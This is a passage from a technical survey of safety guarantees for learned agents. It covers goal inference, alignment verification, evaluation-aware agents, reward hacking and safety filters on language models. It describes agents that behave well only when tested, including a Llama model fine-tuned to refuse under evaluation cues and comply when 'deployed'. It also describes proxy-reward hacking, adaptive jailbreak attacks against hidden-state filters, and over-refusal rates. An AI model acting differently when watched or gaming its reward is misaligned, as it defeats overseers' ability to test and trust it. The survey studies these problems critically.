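A third theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create copies of themselves, but its conditions are very restrictive. The agent has a discount factor γ, which means that a reward in the next round counts γ times as much as the same reward now. The theorem requires three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes all four safety weights. One of those margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and the total is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below one ninth. Reinforcement learning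 researchers commonly use values such as 0.99. The bound on the failure probability also contains a factor that grows as γ shrinks. For any γ that the theorem allows, this factor exceeds 400 million after ten rounds, so the bound is almost uninformative unless the errors are tiny. A design that applied the safety components to one step at a time might avoid this problem, but it would need its own proof.

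### Building the structure in

Applying these proofs to a learned agent would first require showing that training had produced the structure they assume, in which a ranking of concerns or a weighted sum of five components drives the agent's choices. Nayebi's theorems express this requirement through the quantity e, assuming that the agent comes close to maximising the intended sum. This assumption can easily be false. Metoyer's agents with the reset action, for example, fell far short of maximising their reward.

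Designers could respond by building the structure in instead of hoping that training will produce it. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends having symbolic components, such as BDI agents, make an autonomous system's high-level decisions so that engineers can verify them. Learned components could still handle perception and movement. Nayebi similarly suggests hard-wiring the five utilities and having every copy of the agent inherit them, because no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent someone has tampered with will ever misbehave.

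This works for BDI agents, but it gives up much of what makes learned agents useful. Programmers must write the plans, and Dennis and colleagues assumed that the designers knew every context the aircraft could be in. They also wrote a separate stand-in for the planner in each scenario and left open how the method would scale. Hard-wiring a utility function is weaker, because it fixes only what training rewards or what a planner is supposed to maximise. If the planner is a trained network, its goals are as uncertain as before.

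A verified decision-maker also depends on the component that describes its options. Suppose the unmanned aircraft is low on fuel and a learned planner gives it two places to land, a public road and a field full of people that the planner has labelled as empty. The agent will choose the field, which is the most ethical plan according to its beliefs.

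## Theorems on inferring goals from behaviour

A learned agent has no list of goals that an engineer can read, so researchers often try to infer its goals from what it does. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) uses an agent's behaviour and a model of its surroundings to look for the reward function the agent is maximising. Researchers mostly use IRL to learn what people want so that a machine can pursue it, but the mathematics is the same when the observed agent is a machine.

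### Many rewards for one policy

A robot moves between a dock, a hall and a kitchen, with the hall in the middle. In the dock or the kitchen, it can stay put or move to the hall. From the hall, it must go to one of the other two rooms. We watch it head for the kitchen and stay there. The obvious guess is that it gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen and 0 for every other step. We call this the kitchen reward.

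*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the agent's state, the policy's action in each state must lead to a future at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would. The kitchen reward meets this condition, but so does the *degenerate* reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because it makes all futures equally valuable.

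An analyst can simply exclude the zero reward, but many others remain. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a large family of them in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. This is *potential shaping*. If γ is 0.5 and the potential is 4 in the hall and 0 elsewhere, the robot's rewards become:

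| Step | Kitchen reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| dock to dock | 0 | 0 |
| dock to hall | 0 | 2 |
| hall to dock | 0 | −4 |
| hall to kitchen | 1 | −3 |
| kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 1 |
| kitchen to hall | 0 | 2 |

The robot stays in the kitchen under both rewards, although the shaped reward seems to belong to a robot that likes entering the hall and hates leaving it. Under the shaped reward, stepping from the kitchen into the hall gives 2 immediately, while staying gives only 1. But the robot then has to leave the hall again, which gives −3. Never leaving the kitchen is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while going out, coming back and staying is worth 2 − 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.

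As with the cart's alternative costs, the added terms cancel over a whole run, except for the potential of the starting state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy in any environment. They also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, can make the agent act suboptimally unless one assumes more about the environment.

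### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible after an analyst has seen unlimited data of a given kind. Some of their data sources involve a *noisily rational* agent or judge, one that usually picks the better option but makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. Leaving aside rewards for steps that cannot happen or that no run can reach, their main results are:

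| What the analyst observes | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| which actions are optimal in each state | any change that keeps exactly those actions optimal |
| how often a noisily rational agent takes each action | shaping, and redistribution among the outcomes of an action |
| a faultless judge's choices between gambles over whole runs | the scale of the reward, and shaping with equal potential in all starting states |
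| how often a noisy judge prefers one whole run to another | shaping with equal potential in all starting states |
| how often a noisy judge prefers one fragment of a run to another | nothing |

The last row is the most informative because fragments can be single steps. A judge with the kitchen reward prefers staying in the kitchen to stepping into the hall, and a judge with the shaped reward prefers the opposite. Noise in the judge's answers also helps, because the frequency of mistakes shows how much better one option is. A faultless judge always gives the same answer, whether the difference is large or tiny. Using the noise this way requires the analyst to know exactly how it works, and if the judge is the agent under investigation, the analyst also has to trust its answers.

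*Redistribution* is more worrying than shaping. Suppose a robot waiter delivers its tray safely nine times in ten and breaks the glasses otherwise. One reward gives it +1 for a delivery and −9 for a breakage, and another gives −1 for a delivery and +9 for a breakage. Both average zero, so the robot would be equally willing to carry trays under either. If a wet floor raises the chance of a breakage to one half, the average is −4 under the first reward and +4 under the second.

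Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any chosen average reward, some reward function fits all the old data and gives the agent's actions that average wherever the dynamics change. Behaviour in one environment therefore can't guarantee anything about the agent's goal in another. The theorem doesn't show that a learning algorithm would pick such a reward function, and it depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of an action. The ambiguity still matters for claims about values, because they cover new situations. An analyst who only wants to compute an optimal policy for the original environment can usually ignore it.

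### Watching the agent in more than one setting

Making the kitchen robot more short-sighted would reveal which reward it has. With a discount factor of 0.2 and the table's shaped reward, shuttling between the kitchen and the hall is worth about 1.46, while staying in the kitchen is worth 1.25. The robot would therefore shuttle with the shaped reward but stay with the kitchen reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves a related theorem for a broad class of environments. Unless the observed agent weights the next step by γ, every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but a different optimal policy for a planner that discounts by γ.

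In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) turn this into a way of finding the reward. They assume the agent gets a bonus for acting unpredictably, so it takes every action with some probability and better actions more often. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy contains only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add to 1. The n missing numbers are the values of the states. The robot has six rewards but only three independent probabilities, so three numbers are missing, one for each room.

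A second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor gives further equations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that the two policies together determine the reward, up to an added constant, if the two settings differ enough in a precise sense. For the robot, any two different positive discount factors are enough.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that a change in the dynamics can also suffice to identify the reward, but this depends on whether the reward is attached to an action or to a passage between rooms. Suppose a builder reroutes the kitchen's exit so that it leads to the dock. If the shaped reward of 2 belongs to the action of leaving the kitchen, the robot now does best by circling through all three rooms, and we learn that it didn't have the kitchen reward. If the 2 belongs to the passage from the kitchen to the hall, it disappears with that passage. Shaping assigns 0 to the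 new passage, so the robot stays in the kitchen as before. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch attach rewards to a state and an action, as in the first case. In the second case, the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell implies that no change to the floor plan would reveal which reward the robot has while γ stays the same.

Some preferences never affect behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a negative result on variables the agent cannot influence. For instance, a robot that enjoys sunshine but can't change the weather acts like one that doesn't care about sunshine, as long as the weather doesn't alter what else it wants.

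The analyst must also know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried to infer them along with the reward. In a toy problem with only two observed experts, for every pair of discount factors there was a reward that reproduced both experts' policies, and about 40 per cent of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. With the full set of experts, only the true discount factors fitted the observed policies.

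For a learned agent, the assumption of a shared reward may be the hardest to justify. A developer could try to satisfy it by training two agents on the same reward function with different discount factors. But Metoyer's agents did not maximise the reward they were trained on, and the method was meant for finding out things like whether two trained agents have the same goal.

### Opposite goals, same behaviour

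The results so far assume that the analyst knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe an agent as a reward R together with a *planner* p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, ignorance and bias. The analyst sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

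Without restrictions on the planner, any reward fits any policy. The kitchen robot could be any of these:

- a competent planner with the kitchen reward
- a planner that always does as badly as possible, with the negative of the kitchen reward
- a planner that ignores its reward and heads for the kitchen, with any reward at all
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the robot actually does and 0 for everything else

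More observation doesn't help, because all four make the same predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows the whole policy.

Their example with a person is more natural. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one possible hand beats hers, and it is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and trust the probabilities, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the stronger hand. The two goals are exact opposites here, and calling is sensible under either one.

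A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces both, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can be turned into the policy with one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward". So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
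2. The pairs that ignore the reward, or reward whatever the agent does, take only a few lines to build from the policy. They are therefore almost as simple as any pair can be.
3. Negating the reward and making the planner negate it back adds only two minus signs. So any sensible explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple.

They also conjecture that the explanation people would consider sensible is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to include how biased a person is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to include how much of each price was due to bias.

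This conjecture is less secure than the rest of the argument. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may well compute goals and then plans, just as the shortest description of the planets' positions uses laws of motion. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, but simplicity still wouldn't favour it over them or over an explanation that gives the person the opposite goal.

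Explanations that are "about as simple" can still differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely, so two minus signs could matter. However, which explanation needs the minus signs depends on the programming language, because a planner that seeks the lowest total is no harder to write than one that seeks the highest.

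Armstrong and Mindermann think it may still be possible to infer preferences. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a minimal set, with enough data, will be enough to infer the rest, though they don't prove this.

Even the weak assumption that an agent earns more of its own reward than it would by acting at random rules out many possible rewards. Negating a reward also negates every policy's total, so a policy that beats random behaviour under R must do worse than random under −R. The assumption therefore excludes the opposite goal, and also the zero reward, under which all policies score the same. It does not exclude a reward for doing whatever the agent does. To exclude that, we need to assume that the agent sometimes fails to achieve its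 goal, and to specify something about when. We have long experience of how people make mistakes, but much less of how learned agents fail. For example, an analyst who assumed that Metoyer's nearly random agents were good optimisers would have inferred that they were nearly indifferent to outcomes.

### Testing an agent against a known reward

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, ask the easier question of whether an agent's reward function leads to behaviour that is optimal under a tester's own reward function. They call this exact alignment, and the tester may be able to check it without knowing the agent's reward function. They assume that the agent is rational, meaning that it maximises some reward, and that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features.

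Suppose a delivery robot crosses a park, and the two features are steps on the path and steps on flowerbeds. The tester's weights are −1 for a path step and −4 for a flowerbed step. There are two places where the robot has to choose:

- At the pond, it can take six path steps, or one path step and two flowerbed steps. The tester prefers the path, at −6 against −9.
- At the gate, it can take eight path steps or one flowerbed step. The tester prefers the flowerbed, at −4 against −8.

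If the robot's own weights are w₁ for path steps and w₂ for flowerbed steps, it agrees with the tester at the pond if 6w₁ > w₁ + 2w₂, or 5w₁ − 2w₂ > 0. It agrees at the gate if w₂ − 8w₁ > 0. Each inequality keeps one half of the plane of possible weights, which is why this is a half-space test. The robot passes both if w₁ is negative and w₂ is between 2.5 and 8 times w₁. A robot with weights −1 and −3 passes, although its reward differs from the tester's. A robot with weights −1 and −10 fails because it would take the long way round at the gate. Zero weights also fail because the inequalities are strict.

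In general, there is an inequality for each state, each optimal action a and each suboptimal action b. Let Φ(s,a) be the feature totals that the tester expects, discounted over time, if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the tester's optimal policy. The robot's weights w′ must satisfy

w′ · (Φ(s,a) − Φ(s,b)) > 0

If every inequality holds, no single change of action would improve the tester's optimal policy under the robot's reward function, so that policy is also optimal for the robot. Because the inequalities are strict, every policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the tester.

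The number of questions depends on what the tester can ask. With k features, Brown and colleagues need:

- one question, if the robot can report its weights
- at most k questions, if it can report its reward in individual states
- at most k(d + 1) questions, if it can report the long-run values of states and actions, where d is the largest number of states that can follow an action

The tester can also ask which of two routes the robot prefers. In the park example, the tester needs two such questions, one for each inequality. Two were also enough for a gridworld in which a robot must reach its goal on an island without entering the water. In a driving simulator, where the tester's reward had to be estimated from preferences, the best tests classified agents with 100 per cent accuracy, one of them with only six questions. A pilot study that used preferences from real people reached 72 per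 cent accuracy.

If the tester can only see which action the robot takes in a given state, exact verification is impossible. A robot that is indifferent between two actions may choose the right one during the test and the wrong one later.

Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester who can build any environment, and see the robot's entire policy in it, needs only two environments to verify approximate alignment across a whole family of them. The family includes every environment with the same states and the same reward for the tester, whatever its dynamics and discount factor. However, each of the two tests returns an action for every state, which may be a lot of data. The result also extends to new environments because it assumes that a rational robot maximises one fixed reward in all of them. The test doesn't check this assumption, which is most of what "the agent has goal G" means on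 the dispositional reading.

Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the robot and the tester share features. Suppose the robot avoids flowerbeds only when it sees the gardener, but none of the tester's features records whether she is watching when the robot steps on a flowerbed. If the gardener runs the test, the robot can pass and then trample the flowerbeds when she is away.

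### Agents that can recognise a test

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studies agents like this robot, mainly with language models in mind. An *evaluation regime* is a test procedure that can produce only finitely many interaction histories. A hypothesis θ specifies how the agent would behave after every possible history h, including untested ones, given a cue z. The agent is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on a cue that carries some information about whether it is being tested. It needn't understand that it is being tested. A hypothesis is *verifiable* if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities for everything the tester might observe.

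The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The tester sees behaviour on only finitely many histories.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include some in which behaviour depends on the cue.
3. Two different hypotheses give the same behaviour on all the tested histories and different behaviour elsewhere.

It concludes that no test within the regime can distinguish these two hypotheses. The proof multiplies the probabilities of the tester's moves and the agent's replies along each history. The replies have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, so every possible set of results also has the same probability under both.

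Mathematically, the theorem adds very little to ordinary underdetermination. The third assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, and the proof never uses the second. The theorem would also hold for the two thermostats, neither of which can recognise a test.

The cue that lets an agent recognise a test matters more when testers rely on sampling. A statistical certificate based on normal use doesn't require knowing the agent's goal. But if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results are no longer a sample of its normal behaviour, and more tests of the same kind don't help.

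Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a gridworld in which an agent must avoid lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always surrounded a bridge. A hand-written agent that takes risky shortcuts when there are few guardrails failed in 0.008 per cent of 100,000 test episodes, and an agent that is always careful failed in 0.009 per cent. In a second set of layouts, guardrails were present only half the time. The shortcut-taking agent failed in 48 per cent of those episodes and the careful agent in 0.024 per cent.

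The paper also bounds how much an agent's behaviour can differ between testing and normal use. If the two are equally likely beforehand, and I is the information that the agent's observations carry about which one it is in, then the probability of any action differs between them by at most √(2I). For example, a cue that lets the agent guess correctly 55 per cent of the time carries about 0.005 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), so the difference is at most 10 percentage points. This bound is more useful than the theorem because it gives testers a goal, which is to make tests closely resemble normal use. It offers less protection against rare disasters. An agent that misbehaves only on a one-in-a-million cue can satisfy a very tight bound and still misbehave about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

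### The Llama demonstration

To show that a real model can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to answer any request with a "refuse" label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and with a "comply" label when told that it was deployed. When these instructions were worded exactly as in training, it gave the right label for every new request.

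Santos-Grueiro then reworded the announcements and collected 2,880 answers, half of them to reworded evaluation notices and half to reworded deployment notices. Only 459, or 15.9 per cent, were correct:

| Reworded notice | "Refuse" | "Comply" | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| deployment | 501 | 1 | 938 |

The counts don't support the paper's interpretation of the fall from 100 to 15.9 per cent as a "policy risk gap" of 84 points, meaning cases in which the model's policy differed from the one seen under explicit evaluation. Two thirds of the answers had no valid label, and 959 of the 960 valid labels were "refuse". The model never switched to "comply" under a reworded evaluation notice. It seems to have learned to react to particular sentences rather than to their meaning.

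The demonstration shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce a model that switches its behaviour on a cue, and that tests that always include the cue will miss the switch. Santos-Grueiro also takes it as evidence that a general preference for simple solutions won't prevent such behaviour. But the model was trained to switch, so the demonstration doesn't show how often switching arises without such training. Experiments on goal misgeneralisation, in which agents pursue an unintended goal in new surroundings, are better evidence on that question.

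### Access that would settle more

The theorem no longer applies if a tester makes one of its assumptions false. Replaying real requests, or monitoring the agent during normal use, removes much of the difference between tests and other situations. A developer who can identify the cue can delete it from the agent's input, or vary it while keeping everything else the same. For example, the delivery robot would have failed its test if the gardener had hidden behind a hedge.

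A tester with access to the weights isn't limited to checking finitely many histories. A solver like those used on neural controllers could in principle prove that a network's output doesn't depend on a given cue anywhere in a specified region, which would rule out a change in behaviour triggered by that cue within the region. However, someone has to describe the cue and the region, and current verifiers can handle only small networks when the region is large.

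Santos-Grueiro recommends recording the agent's internal activity as well as its answers. Two hypotheses that predict the same answers may predict different activity, in which case the recordings can distinguish them. But the tester also needs to know which activity corresponds to which goal.

Access to an agent's internals could even help tell apart opposite goals that behaviour alone can't distinguish. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who reads the programs can tell which Alice wants the money, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that, but the variables in a trained network have no labels.

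## Guarantees stated against a learned specification

No programmer can write "never gives harmful advice" as an inequality, but people can often recognise harmful advice. Developers therefore collect human judgements, train a network to reproduce them, and use that network as the specification. Engineers can then try to prove that a system never enters a state that the network labels unsafe. Even with a flawless proof, the assurance against harm depends on how well the network's labels match people's judgements in the states the system visits.

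Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the states labelled safe is harmful. A system that visits 1,000 of these states, drawn independently at random, meets a harmful one with probability 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5 per cent. But an agent with a goal doesn't draw its states at random. If fraud is profitable and a filter blocks every fraud that the network labels harmful, the only frauds left are the ones it mislabels as safe. An agent that searches for profit may then commit one on every run without leaving the certified set.

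### When a higher score means a worse result

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that optimise a *proxy*, a reward function that stands in for the true one. It calls the two rewards *hackable* if an agent could switch from one policy to another and raise its proxy reward while lowering its true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than another under the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy gives a reward only for the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher under the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but is worth less to the owner.

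Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is harmless only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose the robot can also act at random, and it cleans the attic on nine days out of ten and no other room. The proxy scores this higher than cleaning only the kitchen every day, by 0.9 to 0, while the owner prefers the kitchen, by 1 to 0.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can randomise freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards assigns every policy the same value. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current step. It makes no assumptions about how the environment responds to actions.

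The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected total reward is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it. The total is therefore linear in these frequencies. If two reward functions increase in different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises one total and lowers the other, and randomising policies makes small changes in any direction possible. The same argument applies among policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy, because small changes are possible there too.

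With a finite list of policies, a proxy can differ from the true reward and still be safe to optimise. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original result by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any proxy that isn't indifferent between them must either agree with the true ranking or reverse it. The paper also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan with an inexact world model, but finds no matching exception for finite lists.

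These theorems show only that hacking is possible. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts policies that no training process would find. Under it, a dishwashing reward is hackable if some policy washes no dishes but solves climate change. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using them only to train policies in a controlled setting, and to validate those policies before deployment.

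*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition for proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference robot cleans each room every other day, it earns an average true reward of 1.5. The proxy that forgets the kitchen passes this test because the policy that maximizes it earns at least 2. The proxy that rewards only attic cleaning fails if the robot cleans nothing else. This definition is closer to what developers need to know, but they still have to know the true reward to apply it.

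### Small average errors and large losses

Developers usually judge a learned reward by its average error on data like the training data, but that average can be small even when the reward leads an agent to a very bad outcome. Suppose the best ordinary state has a true reward of 1 per step, and the learned reward is exact in every state but one. That state makes up 1 in 10,000 of the data, and its true reward is −100, but the network predicts +10. The average error is only 0.011. An agent that maximizes the learned reward will go to this state and stay there if it can. Its *regret*, the loss compared with the best policy, will then be 101 per step.

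A bound on the largest error would rule this out. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than e, an agent that maximises it loses at most 2e per step, because the learned reward can be at most e too high for the policy the agent chooses and e too low for the best one. But finite data cannot establish this bound without further assumptions, and *Correlated Proxies* reports that rewards learned from human data often fail to generalise beyond the behaviour seen in training.

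Errors can also be systematic. People asked to rate a situation may consider what it leads to as well as what it is worth in itself. A rater might give high marks to an ambulance with a full tank because it can reach patients. An agent trained on those marks could learn to value a full tank for its own sake and stay parked at the petrol station. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, in a small example, that a standard reward-learning method makes this kind of mistake when ratings reflect long-run value. Even a slight confusion of means with ends is enough to make the resulting policy severely misaligned.

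### What the specification leaves out

A learned reward can also fail because it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which several valuable attributes compete for limited resources, and a robot optimises a proxy that includes only some of them.

In one of their examples, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. Its proxy is revenue plus engagement. As the system moves resources towards these two, anyone checking it would see the proxy and the true utility rise together, until all four attributes equal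 5 and utility is 20. The proxy can still go higher, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

Here the omitted attributes stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot eventually pushes utility below any given level. This holds for every proxy that increases with each attribute it includes, and for any optimisation method that keeps raising the proxy towards its maximum. The theorem also requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns.

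They also analyse two remedies. A robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged can't cause this kind of loss, but it has to protect things nobody has listed. Alternatively, a person can keep replacing the proxy with one based on the attributes that currently matter most. Each round improves utility, provided the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person intervenes.

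Combining the remedies works best. In each round, the robot trades an attribute that matters most at the margin against one that matters least, and leaves the rest alone. Trading diversity for revenue brings both to 5, and trading well-being for engagement brings those two to 5 as well, which gives the maximum utility of 20. This works even though no single proxy is complete, but the person must know what matters most at each stage, and the robot must let the person change its objective.

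### Constraints learned from demonstrations

Engineers can infer a specification from what careful people avoid, instead of asking people for labels. A careful driver whose brakes slow the car at 5 m/s² never travels at 20 m/s when 30 metres from an obstacle, because stopping takes 40 metres. A learner that sees many such drives may conclude that this state is forbidden, although the actual rule is only not to hit the obstacle.

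*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that a constraint learned from demonstrations is a *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes this set from a known constraint. Learning the set can help a safety filter, which has to keep the system out of states it can't recover from. But the set depends on the demonstrator's physical abilities, such as how quickly it can brake, as well as on the rule.

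If engineers transfer the learned constraint to a truck that brakes at 3 m/s², it will allow 20 m/s at 50 metres, although the truck, like the car on the wet road, can't stop in that distance. For a car that brakes at 8 m/s², it will forbid that speed at 30 metres, although the car needs only 25 metres to stop. A proof that either vehicle respects the constraint could be correct even though the constraint is wrong for that vehicle. The same may happen when an AI agent learns limits from people, if it can recover from mistakes that they can't, or if they can recover from mistakes that it can't.

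### Barrier functions on a language model's hidden states

Some researchers now apply these tools to language models, which write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's *hidden state* as the state. This is the list of numbers that the model computes at an intermediate layer for each token. The paper's method, BarrierSteer, trains small networks as barrier functions, and the safe set contains the hidden states that every network scores as non-negative.

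Human annotators or automated classifiers label whole responses, so every token in an unsafe response is labeled unsafe, including harmless opening words. During generation, the filter checks each hidden state and makes the smallest change needed, if any, to satisfy the barrier condition. This method assumes that the filter can move the hidden state in any direction and that a linear approximation is good enough for one step.

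Under these assumptions, Tran and colleagues prove that the correction locally keeps a safe hidden state safe and moves an unsafe one back towards the safe set. At the setting used in their main experiments, the condition requires a violation to shrink by only 1 per cent per token. Halving the violation could therefore take about 69 tokens, even if the approximation held throughout. They acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how well the learned barriers capture the intended meaning of safety, and that it is not a strict worst-case guarantee for the generated text.

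The effects in the experiments are larger than the theorem guarantees. The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced harmful answers, without and with BarrierSteer. The familiar attacks use nine methods that were also used to produce training data, but they request kinds of harmful behaviour that the data did not include. The adaptive attack optimises its prompts against the defended model.

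| Model | Familiar attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 |

The results for Gemma resemble the fraud example. The filter stopped every familiar attack, but an attacker that searched for its mistakes still succeeded more than half the time. The filter also lowered Qwen's score on school mathematics problems from 24.9 to 13.0 per cent. Stronger steering reduced successful attacks on Qwen further, but at the strongest setting the model refused 77 per cent of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution.

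An automated classifier decided which answers counted as harmful in the attack tests, and Tran and colleagues cite the same classifier as a source of labels. If it also labelled the training data, the low attack rates partly show that the barriers learned to reproduce its labels.

A barrier condition allows the state to come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small error in the score could hide a violation. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a margin using a *barrier Lyapunov function*, which grows without limit as the state approaches the edge of the margin. The state is the set of token positions in an idealised language model, where they change continuously from layer to layer. The filter adjusts the first token to control a toxicity score computed from the last one, and the safe set contains the states where that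 score is below a threshold by at least the margin.

Singh and colleagues prove that the score never enters the margin, as long as the state starts suitably and stays in a region where the first token can influence the score. The proof also assumes that corrections are continuous in time and unlimited in size. They say the result concerns their model and score, not a deployed language model.

The filter was tested on a toy model with two tokens. The score measured the last token's distance from a "safe" direction fixed by hand, and no person or classifier labelled any text. The median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter. In two of 150 trials, the score still entered the 0.1 margin, possibly because the simulation applied corrections in discrete steps.

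The margin is useful for learned specifications because it can compensate for a known error. If a smooth approximation of a toxicity classifier is always within 0.04 of the classifier's score, keeping the approximation at least 0.1 below the threshold keeps the classifier's score at least 0.06 below it. The same argument would apply to the gap between a classifier and human judgement only if someone could bound that gap in every state the model can reach.

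### Filters on what an agent does

Agents that drive cars or buy goods can cause harm with text that looks harmless, and refusing to act can also be dangerous. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore train a language model to filter an agent's actions and propose safe alternatives. The state is an encoding of the text describing the agent's situation. As in reachability analysis, the safe set contains the states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever.

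Pandya and colleagues define failure by outcomes, such as hitting an obstacle or checking out with more than $50 of goods, and use a simulator to measure how close the agent is to failing. This avoids relying on people or classifiers to judge whether text sounds dangerous. But the simulator must measure outcomes reliably, and they say building one that does is still an open problem in many areas.

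The theory describes an ideal filter that intervenes only when failure would otherwise become unavoidable. The trained filter approximates this ideal, but no proof bounds its errors. When it drove a simulated car by itself, it failed in 18.8 per cent of runs, compared with 13.2 per cent for a version that could read the car's true position. It recognised only 56 per cent of the proposed actions after which its own recovery policy would have failed. In the shopping test, it kept seven of eight carts within budget, the same number as GPT-4o.

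The strongest guarantee for language-model agents comes from a method that doesn't learn its specification at all. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat the language model as an unknown controller and the software it operates as the plant. The state is a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files and whether somebody has confirmed the change. Engineers choose these facts and decide which combinations count as irreversible harm. Their method then works as follows:

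1. Count in ordinary logs how often each type of tool call, in each state, led to each result.
2. Surround the estimated probabilities with a range wide enough to contain the true ones, with a chosen confidence.
3. Work backwards from the end of the task, always assuming the worst permitted action and the worst probabilities in the range.
4. Forbid actions until the resulting bound on the risk of harm is within budget.

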